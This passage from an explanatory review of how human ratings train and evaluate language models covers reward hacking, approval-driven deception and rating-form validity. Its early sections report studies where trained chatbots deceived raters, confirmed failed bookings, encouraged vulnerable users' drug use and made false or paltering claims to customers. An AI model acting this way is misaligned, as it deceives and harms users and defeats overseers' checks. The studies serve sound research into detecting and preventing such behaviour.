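Chandna and colleagues fixed problems in the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment.

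To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues removed the story again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original set-up. They define reward hacking as rising reward with falling correctness, so by their definition it had disappeared even without the story. This conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since the older model or its prompts must also have contributed.

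Their definition is also stricter than the original concern, which applies whenever approval rises faster than correctness. A model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to persuade. Testing this requires human raters, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study. The repaired model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody has tested whether raters find these errors harder to catch than the ones it made before training. Its accuracy and the raters' false positive rate could both have risen.

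The reanalysis also leaves the programming result largely unresolved. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Most descriptions were complete, though, so the model had a much better chance of learning to be correct than it had on the stories. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The original researchers also designed the reward to imitate hurried testing, so the result is only weak evidence about reward models built from actual ratings.

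Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. They argued that real raters do not have time to check a long article for every answer, and that the judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. They also pointed out that cutting long texts is common in training software, particularly for companies without the computing power of the largest labs. They still considered the deception unintended, because they had neither prompted the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

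The reply is only partly convincing. As Chandna and colleagues note, judges in the earlier research had other help, such as debates and a tool that verified quotations. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage on screen, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The reply also doesn't explain why most of the story had to be withheld from the model in training. Chandna and colleagues are not quite right that the paper never mentions any of this, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the paper calls its procedure standard, and few readers would have inferred from that table that the reward model could not check the answers.

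The human error rates are still sound measurements of how raters with three or ten minutes judged these outputs. They show that a model's wrong answers can become much harder to catch while the model gets no better. The claim that ordinary RLHF caused the change is in doubt, because a developer would normally give both the model and the reward model the text a question is about.

### Training on simulated users' approval

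Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval can reward models for misleading people. They distinguish paid raters, who have instructions to judge an answer, from users, who may reward what pleases them, as with the GPT-4o update. Carroll had already worked on an experiment with user feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

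Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to confirm bookings that had failed, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Anyone who saw only the conversation would also be pleased with a confirmation, because they wouldn't find out that the booking had failed until the day of the flight.

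In another scenario, users described temptations such as drug use or theft to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage them and treat everyone else normally. An evaluation that averages over all users could easily miss this, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

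The simulation made vulnerable users easy to identify. The researchers had instructed a language model to write background details implying that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Real users may give fewer clues. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit a small group of users if they are recognizable and reward harmful answers, but not how many real users fit that description.

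In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured approval and truthfulness separately in three simulated markets. They had two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They trained each model on the versions that most of a 20-member simulated audience preferred, then had GPT-4o check new messages for false claims and other undesirable content. Such content became more common after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and content type.

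The paper reports these increases as relative changes, which makes some of them look larger than they are. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, but only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the simulated audience preferred the trained version of both models. Training on approval therefore does not always make a model less truthful, even when approval rises.

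El and Zou also checked whether the simulated audience's preferences resembled those of real people. In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original's 56.2% of the time. The gain in approval therefore extended to real people, but there is only weak evidence that this model made more false claims after training.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

False claims increased far more in a simulated shop. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot helped customers choose between three products, such as televisions, whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers trained Llama models on ratings from a larger language model playing the customer. The simulated customer rated the conversation immediately in one version of the training, and in the other only after learning whether the product it had chosen met its requirement.

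Training a chatbot on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction while the actual value of their choices fell. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the chatbot had started to say about the feature a customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's data showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
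| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot was not much worse at telling which products had the feature. The researchers compared its claims with the probabilities it gave when asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between those probabilities and its claims.

Training also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more common. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. On a scale from −1 to 1, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 points in the value of a customer's choice before training and 0.89 points after. A rater who checked each sentence of such an answer against a source would find nothing false. However, the figures for paltering are less trustworthy than those for false claims about features, which the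 researchers could compare with the product data. Another language model identified the paltering, and people who labeled this and similar kinds of misleading language agreed very little (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18).

Two hundred people then tried the chatbots in the shop, half with each version. They rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

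| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots would have scored about equally in an evaluation based on immediate satisfaction. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's satisfaction did not correlate significantly with the value of what they chose.

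The study with people did not include the untrained model, so the evidence that training made the chatbot worse comes from the simulations. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, and the result might differ with other products.

Training on immediate ratings in the shop also made the models more misleading elsewhere, though by less. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested them on requests to 100 other kinds of AI assistant and on political topics. Paltering, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric all became more common, by about 8% to 10% on the assistant requests and 4% to 10% on the political topics, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. These figures again rely on a language model's labels. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding hallucination was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training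 on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training on ratings given after the outcome.

Delaying the rating helps because the chatbot can influence what a customer expects from a television but not what the television can do. Liang and colleagues argue that even a simulated outcome can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the chatbot's reply does not affect the simulation. In the shop, simulating the outcome only required looking up a product's features. For advice about an illness or a marriage, it would require predicting what happens to a person over months or years.

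## Whether separate rating items measure separate things

A developer who does not want to train on a single overall rating can ask raters to score accuracy, usefulness and safety separately. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chip company Nvidia collected five scores per answer and trained a reward model to predict each of them, partly to keep it from rating answers highly for being wordy. Separate items work only if raters judge each property separately.

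### The multi-method test

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described the classic test of discriminant validity. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. They need the second method because every score reflects both the property and the method, so two scores from the same form may correlate because of the form.

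For chatbot answers, one method is the rating form. The other could be a fact-check by someone who never sees the ratings, together with a trial of whether people do better at a task with the answer. The correlations might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Usefulness item | Fact-check | Task result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy item | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Usefulness item | | 0.36 | 0.35 |
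| Fact-check | | | 0.30 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Two measures of the same property should correlate clearly above zero. The accuracy item does so with the fact-check (0.40), and the usefulness item with the task result (0.35).
- These correlations should be higher than those between different properties measured by different methods. Accuracy passes narrowly. Usefulness fails, because the usefulness item predicts the fact-check (0.36) slightly better than it predicts the task result.
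- They should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method. Both items fail badly, since they correlate at 0.90 with each other.
- The properties should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this takes at least three properties, so the developer would have to add safety.

In this example, the accuracy item adds little. The usefulness item alone accounts for 13% of the variation in the fact-check, and adding the accuracy item raises this to 16%. Showing this requires the usefulness item's correlation with the fact-check (0.36) as well as the correlations of 0.90 and 0.40. If the usefulness item were unrelated to the fact-check, the two items together would account for 84% of the variation, because the small difference between them would then be mostly about truth. The fact-check also has to be reliable,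 because noise in it limits these correlations just as noise in the ratings does.

Separate rating items have often failed to measure separate things. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The four ratings correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but each correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

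A second rater is a weaker substitute for a second method. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions of one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different methods (validity). Agreement between two people who read the same answer and fill in the same form is near the reliability end. Comparing raters can still reveal that items fail to measure separate traits. In Chi's 1937 study of the halo effect, ratings of the same trait by different raters generally correlated no more highly than ratings of different traits by the same rater.

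Statisticians later turned the comparison into formal models that estimate how much each property and method contributes. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent paper that revises the test, lists problems with these models: the calculations often fail to converge, properties and methods are hard to tell apart, and experts disagree about which model to use.

### Separating a halo effect from a real connection

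The psychologist Edward Thorndike inferred a halo effect in 1920 partly because ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seemed far too high. This argument does not work for ratings of accuracy and usefulness, because the two properties are connected, as in the rice example. A high correlation between them could come from a halo effect, from accurate judgments of related properties, or from both.

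An experiment can remove the real connection between truth, style and safety by using answers in which the three vary independently. Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Every version of the answer recommends vinegar, but half correctly call it an acid and half call it an alkali. Half tell the user to unplug the kettle before rinsing it, and half say to leave it plugged in. Half are warm and neatly laid out, and half give the same steps in a dull block of text. Combining these choices gives eight versions, so 40 such questions give 320 answers. Each rater sees only one version per question.

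The average effects on a five-point scale might be as follows (again invented):

| Change to the answer | Accuracy item | Usefulness item | Safety item |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Plain style made pleasing | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Unsafe step made safe | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.4 |

The increases of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for safety in the layout row are halo effects, because a pleasing layout does not change whether vinegar is an acid or whether the advice is safe. The usefulness column is harder to interpret, since a clear layout may help the user, and an answer that causes an electric shock is less useful. The increase in accuracy from the safe step is also ambiguous, because some raters may consider dangerous advice "inaccurate." The form therefore has to define the accuracy item as covering only factual claims.

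The design can also show whether style affects accuracy scores more when an answer is false. Suppose pleasing style raises the accuracy score of false answers from 2.6 to 3.4, but that of true answers only from 3.8 to 4.0. The average effect is still 0.5, but the gap between true and false answers shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.6, so raters would find it harder to tell them apart when the style is pleasing.

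Some experiments on style use parts of this design. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of right and wrong answers but asked only about correctness. Hosking and colleagues used several items but did not control how many errors each style contained, which depended on the model's output. Their distractor test varied relevance rather than truth.

### Correlations in public datasets

The HelpSteer datasets show how closely such items correlate. Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the first version, *HelpSteer* (2023), a single rater scored each answer. In the second, Wang and colleagues used at least three raters per answer, from a pool of about 1,000, and each rater scored all five items. The table shows how each item correlated with helpfulness.

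| Item | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the first version, correctness alone accounted for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (0.8525²). Adding the other three items raised this to only 73.0%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor because newer models nearly always write coherently, so factual accuracy matters more. Some of the increase could simply come from averaging several raters, which reduces noise in the scores and so raises the correlations between them. The answers in the second version also varied more in helpfulness and correctness, which raises the correlations too.

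The instructions also made a high correlation likely. They described helpfulness as an overall quality rating, and they defined correctness to include completeness and carrying out the task. Raters were supposed to take points off on both items if an answer left out half of what the user had asked for, even if everything in it was true. They were supposed to give an answer a 0 for correctness if it was irrelevant to the prompt.

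Even so, overlapping definitions may explain only part of the correlation. After filtering, the agreement between two raters (a weighted kappa) was 0.79 for both items, which implies a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of three raters. If raters' errors on the two items were independent, the averages could not correlate above about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same property. The actual correlation of 0.94 suggests that a rater who scored an answer too high on one item tended to do so on the other, although the margin is small and kappa only approximates reliability. A halo effect would produce such linked errors, but so would differences in strictness, because a harsh rater gives low scores on everything.

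The low correlations for complexity and verbosity show that raters did not give every item the same score. But these two items are descriptive, and neither end of the scale is better, so a rater who likes an answer has no reason to score it higher or lower on them. Higher coherence is better, but coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation to correlate with other items. The form also had a pass/fail item for safety, but the published correlations do not include it, so they cannot show whether raters separated safety from usefulness.

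A newer dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), instead records preferences with written reasons. About 49% of the reasons contain a word linked to correctness, compared with 62% for science and mathematics prompts. These words include "complete," "missing" and "informative," so this count also mixes truth with thoroughness.

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent raters, asked participants to score answers on seven attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports average scores ranging from 63.7 for creativity to 85.1 for safety, with 79.2 for factuality and 81.6 for helpfulness. These differences do not establish discriminant validity, because a participant could score every attribute from one overall impression of the answer and still always rate safety a little higher. Participants also scored only answers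 they had already chosen, and did so after the conversation had ended.

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the attributes: people's perceptions and formulas based on wording. Participants who said that an attribute mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on the formula for it. The two measures were therefore not interchangeable, although a formula based on wording may be a poor measure of something like factuality.

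Correlations between items can be even higher when scores are averaged by model, as on a leaderboard. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), users rated 776 conversations with audio models on several dimensions. Response quality and task completion correlated at 0.79. Ratings of how well the model understood the user correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.67 across conversations, but at 0.95 across the averages of the seven models. No other dimension had a lower correlation with satisfaction across model averages, so ranking the models by almost any item would have given much the same order as ranking them by satisfaction. Some models may be better at everything, but either way an extra column on such a leaderboard adds little information.

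### Ratings of AI tutors

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to repeating Chi's comparison using modern chatbots. People with teaching experience read 210 pairs of conversations about mathematics problems. They did not know that one conversation in each pair had a human tutor and the other an AI tutor. Five raters judged each pair on conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding (helping a student find the solution without giving it away). Each rater answered all four items in turn.

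Different raters agreed little on the same quality, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.25. One rater's answers about different qualities agreed more than different raters' answers about the same quality, so the answers depended more on the rater than on the quality being rated. The researchers say that the qualities may overlap by definition, in the raters' perception, or both.

The scores also rose together when the researchers grouped the pairs by how many times the human tutor had tried to scaffold. Scores ran from −5 (all five raters preferred the human) to 5 (all preferred the AI). When the human tutor had made three attempts instead of one, the AI tutor's score rose from 0.18 to 1.28 for scaffolding, from 0.04 to 1.39 for empathy and from 0.16 to 1.28 for conciseness. The groups contained different conversations, so the human tutors may really have done worse on all three qualities when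 students were struggling.

Raters judged the AI tutor more concise 74% of the time when its conversation was the shorter one, and still in most cases when the human tutor's was shorter. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that engaging replies may have seemed more concise. But raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation, and their instructions defined conciseness as making progress, so the total number of messages is a poor check on their ratings.

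### Rasch models and strict raters

Rasch models, which come from educational testing, can separate a rater's strictness from the quality of an answer. The version with rater terms assumes that

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − ρ − τ<sub>k</sub>

Here P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a rater gives the score k, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the score just below it, so the left side is the log-odds of the higher of the two scores. On the right, θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the item, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the threshold for the step from k−1 to k.

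Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the item a difficulty of 0.2 and the step between two scores a threshold of 0.1. For a harsh rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of giving the higher score rather than the lower one are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, so when she is choosing between the two, she gives the higher one 55% of the time. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 does so 77% of the time. Fitting the model to many such ratings estimates all the terms together.

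The correction can matter a lot when raters see different answers. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two people rated how trustworthy the same 180 AI-written claims would seem to an average reader. One gave an average of 3.53 out of 5 and the other 2.75. If each had rated a different model's claims, two equally good models could have appeared 0.78 points apart, about 20% of the scale's range. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), two trained essay graders differed by only about 1%.

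The model can estimate severity only if raters score some of the same answers or are linked through others who do. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish a harsh rater from one who received bad answers.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a Rasch model to human raters, whereas much recent work applies such models to AI raters. It used OpenAI's ratings of news summaries, in which 15 trained raters scored factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. One of the harsh raters also stood out for avoiding the ends of the scale.

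A summarizer trained on human-written summaries ranked above one trained with human feedback in the raw averages. A related statistical model without rater terms reversed their order, and adding the rater terms changed the ranking more drastically. Differences in rater strictness were therefore not the only reason the ranking changed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fit the statistical model to each summarizer separately because they could not estimate a joint model. Quality estimates from separate fits can be compared only if they share a common zero point, so the new ranking is less certain than the finding that raters differed in strictness.

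A rater's severity may also vary from answer to answer. The two raters in the study by Kanaan and colleagues disagreed mainly in the middle and upper part of the scale, so subtracting a constant from the lenient rater's scores would not have made the two sets of scores match. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a more flexible model because standard ones usually treat severity as constant across everything a person rates and don't account for rating order.

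### One quality term for several items

The equation gives each answer only one quality, θ, however many items are on the form, so it treats safety and usefulness as easier or harder tests of the same thing. A developer who believes they are separate has to fit each item on its own or use a model with several quality terms. A good fit to the simple model does not justify combining the items, because the fit would also improve if there were a strong halo effect, with raters recording one overall impression on every item.

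The model's residuals can still reveal some halo effects. Sunkavalli subtracted the scores that a Rasch model predicted for student essays from the actual scores, then checked whether these residuals correlated across items within each rater. Such correlations are better evidence of halo than correlations between raw scores, because the model has already accounted for essay quality and rater harshness. An early comparison suggested that AI judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but a comparison on the same scoring forms found no credible difference.

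This method misses a halo effect that all raters share. If every rater gives a neatly written essay extra points on every item, the model includes those points in its estimate of the essay's quality, so they don't appear in the residuals. The residuals can also correlate without a halo effect, for example when an essay has strong grammar and spelling but a weak argument.

### How shared bias becomes quality

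The same problem affects the quality scores. Suppose a plain, true answer has a real quality of 0.4 and a confident, false one has −0.5, but confidence adds 1.2 to the log-odds for every rater. The model estimates the false answer's quality as 0.7 and ranks it first. No rater looks unusually lenient, because all of them made the same mistake. If raters differ in how much they like confidence, the quality estimates still include the average effect, and only the differences between raters show up as poor fit.

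The model cannot detect leniency across the whole panel either. It estimates only how strict raters are relative to each other, and analysts usually set their average severity to zero. A panel that passes too many unsafe answers therefore gets the same average severity estimate as a careful one.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applied a faceted Rasch model to people's ratings of social media comments. Under this model, a harsh rater and a lenient rater should give the same comment different scores, so their disagreement does not mean that either is careless.

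The quality estimates also depend on who is on the panel. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The standard checks of fit looked good. The resulting quality scores correlated at 0.41 with those from a panel of larger AI judges, and the correlation rose to 0.69 when the crowdworkers were left out. The model adjusted for raters' strictness both times, so the experts and the full panel must have differed in more than strictness. The higher correlation does not show that the experts were right, because they and the AI judges could share a bias.

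In their study of hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's score at a value estimated from people's ratings, then used those scores as the standard for measuring how nine AI models deviated. This method can show that a model is stricter than people, or stricter about comments on one group than on another. But any prejudice that most of the human raters shared is already part of the scale, so a model without it would appear biased.

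A developer could add a term for style to the equation, but could not use ordinary ratings to separate the effect of style from the effect of truth. The crossed design makes this possible because half of its confident answers are true and half are false.

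## How the design of the rating task changes its validity

Developers have to change the rating task itself to reduce errors that nearly all raters make, because correcting for strict or lenient raters does not remove these errors. They can change the items on the form, the checks raters must do, the answer options, or what raters know about the model. Researchers can test whether such a change makes ratings more valid by having comparable raters judge the same model outputs under the old and new designs, then comparing the ratings with gold labels or measured outcomes. Most studies of form design measure only how well raters agree.

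### Yes/no items and their layout

One overall rating per answer is the cheapest design, but it doesn't show how the rater weighed each fault. A common alternative is to include a yes/no item for each kind of error. This records more detail, but it doesn't supply knowledge that raters lack. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues had a separate item for factual errors and still missed most of them.

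The layout of the items also affects the ratings. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts, and three raters per layout labeled each tweet. The table shows the share of ratings that marked a tweet as offensive or hateful.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
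|---|---|---|
| Both items on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters marked the fewest tweets when both labels were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that some raters ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the labels together led them to distinguish the two more sharply. When raters went through all their tweets twice, they used each label less if it came in the second round. Fatigue could explain this, but the researchers did not test for it.

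Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. Its accuracy, averaged over tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The one-screen labels produced the worst model for offensive language. Because the test labels came from the same raters and layouts, these scores measure how well a model reproduced people's labels, not which layout was most valid. They do not recommend any of the five layouts.

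Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, later measured how much the layouts affected the labels. The share of tweets marked offensive varied between layouts with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share marked hateful varied with a standard deviation of 2.7. Drawing a different random sample of 3,000 tweets would typically change either share by less than one point. When a developer reports what percentage of a model's answers are unsafe, the rating form could therefore cause more error than the choice of answers, and collecting more answers with the same form would not reduce that error.

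Reiter and colleagues also had seven language models label the tweets under different prompt designs. Putting the two items together lowered the share of tweets marked offensive by about six percentage points for people, but raised it by nearly three for the models. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges therefore can't assume that a form tested on people will work the same way with models.

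The evidence on item order is mixed. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues (2023) describe, raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech item came first and 39.3% when it came second. In Kern and colleagues' own study, the same change in order within each tweet made a difference of only 1.4 percentage points.

The order of the texts may also affect ratings. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective texts in a row. Giving each rater a different random order is easy and keeps such effects from always favoring the same answers, though it also adds noise.

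Other additions to the task can change ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a step that drew on raters' own experiences raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 and lengthened the median session from 44 to 51 minutes. Without gold labels, the higher ratings could mean either that these raters recognized harms that others missed or that the step made them more inclined to see harm.

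### Suggested labels

Some rating forms show raters an AI system's answer to review. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this design with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to excerpts from community conversations. In the main comparison, a label counted as chosen if at least three of five raters picked it. Raters who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, while those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the form displayed them. Raters who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

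Agreement also rose when the form had already highlighted GPT-4's labels. All five raters chose 38% of those labels, compared with 8% when they worked without the highlighting. This increase is not evidence of validity, because people who copy the same suggestion will agree whether or not it is right. The themes were open to interpretation and had no independent gold labels, so the assisted labels could be better or worse than the unassisted ones.

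However, the assisted labels were unsuitable for evaluating GPT-4. The same GPT-4 output had an F1 score, which falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones, of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Raters found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from an AI. Showing raters quoted evidence without a verdict, which Jain and colleagues tested, is safer because it gives them no answer to copy.

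### Marked errors in translation

Machine translation researchers have compared rating designs for longer than chatbot researchers have. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated translations from WMT, an annual competition. Professional translators highlighted each error and labelled its type and severity, and a formula converted the errors into a score. Crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals also rated the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6.

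The table shows where each design ranked the human translations among ten competitors, most of them machine translation systems.

| Human translation | Official WMT score | Crowd, simple scale | Professionals, simple scale | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
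| Chinese to English, A | No score | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

The official scores for Chinese came from crowdworkers who compared each translation with a human reference translation and did not use the Chinese original. Those for German came from a mix of researchers and translators. These scores therefore differ from the professionals' error marking in more than the rating form. The two simple-scale columns are easier to compare, and they suggest the choice of raters mattered more than the form. Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation whichever form they used. But they gave three ratings per passage and the crowd gave one, so some of the difference may be noise.

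Freitag and colleagues had no outside measure of translation quality, such as whether readers understood the text correctly. Their best evidence of validity is that professional raters scored professional translations above machine translations, which were probably worse in 2020.

The researchers say that error marking showed the gap between human and machine translations more clearly, but the size of this advantage is doubtful. For Chinese, the weaker human translation's lead over the best machine was 1.9 times the full range of machine scores on the simple scale, and 1.7 times with marked errors. The two designs' scores for individual passages had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. This disagreement matters for training, which uses ratings of individual answers more than overall rankings.

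Marking errors also requires many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimate that producing a ranking close to the one from their full data would take 951 passage ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese.

WMT has since adopted a simpler version for most languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional raters used Error Span Annotation, in which they mark errors as minor or major, without naming the type, and then give a score. Two language pairs kept the more detailed scheme. For its next evaluation, WMT (2026) chose a contrastive version, which shows raters several translations of the same text. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems in the resulting data.

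Some translation studies have raters score overall meaning instead of marking errors. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, used a calibrated scale of how closely a translation matches the meaning of the original, and told raters to ignore style.

Even an expert marking errors in a chatbot's answer must first find the evidence to check it against, because the answer may draw on facts from anywhere. A translator, by contrast, can check a whole translation against the source text.

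### Anchored categories

An anchored scale describes what particular scores mean. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) anchored a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. A score between 45 and 60, for example, means that a translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. The paper compared this version with ordinary Error Span Annotation. Professional translators rated one translation at a time in both.

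With the new form, the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds. The researchers also rewrote the guidelines and added a tutorial and colors, so the anchors may account for only part of the improvement. Their measure of the model ranking's stability barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.962, although they describe the new ranking as more stable.

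In a second experiment, raters saw up to four translations at once. Showing three instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the gap between raters from 20 points to 17. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. They may have missed real errors or marked fewer false ones, and there were no gold labels to distinguish the two. The experiments tested agreement and stability, so they provide no direct evidence that either change made the ratings more valid.

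Anchors, the descriptions attached to points on a rating scale, do not always produce agreement. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a description for every point on their scales but still disagreed widely, partly because one description combined two different faults.

### Checking claim by claim

A verification item can require the rater to record the evidence behind a verdict. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used such items to build a test for AI fact-checkers. They collected 170 answers from language models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Another model split the answers into 1,913 claims.

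Three professional raters judged every claim. They read the question, the full answer and up to ten web pages that the researchers had collected from approved domains, such as those of government bodies and newspapers. When they could settle a claim, they normally recorded the page and passage that settled it. One answer included the claim that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan. The recorded passage states that ambulances are free, and the record includes a date because the rule could change.

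Three raters checked each claim, which cost about $7.50 and took nine minutes of their combined time. An average answer had 11.3 claims, so checking one answer cost about $85 and took an hour and 40 minutes of work.

Two more people relabeled a sample of 50 claims, and both agreed with the original verdict on 94% of them. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The new raters saw the passage that the original raters had used, so the result shows that people interpret the same passage in the same way. It does not show whether they would have found that passage themselves, or whether a better source would have changed the verdict. The original raters did not search freely either, but chose from the collected pages.

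Other rules also affected the labels. Raters stopped reading once they found a page that settled the claim, so they could miss a later page that contradicted it. If one rater found a claim supported and the other two found too little evidence, the final label was "supported." This rule is reasonable when one rater finds a passage that the others overlooked, but one rater's misreading can also determine the label. The passage is recorded, so others can at least check it.

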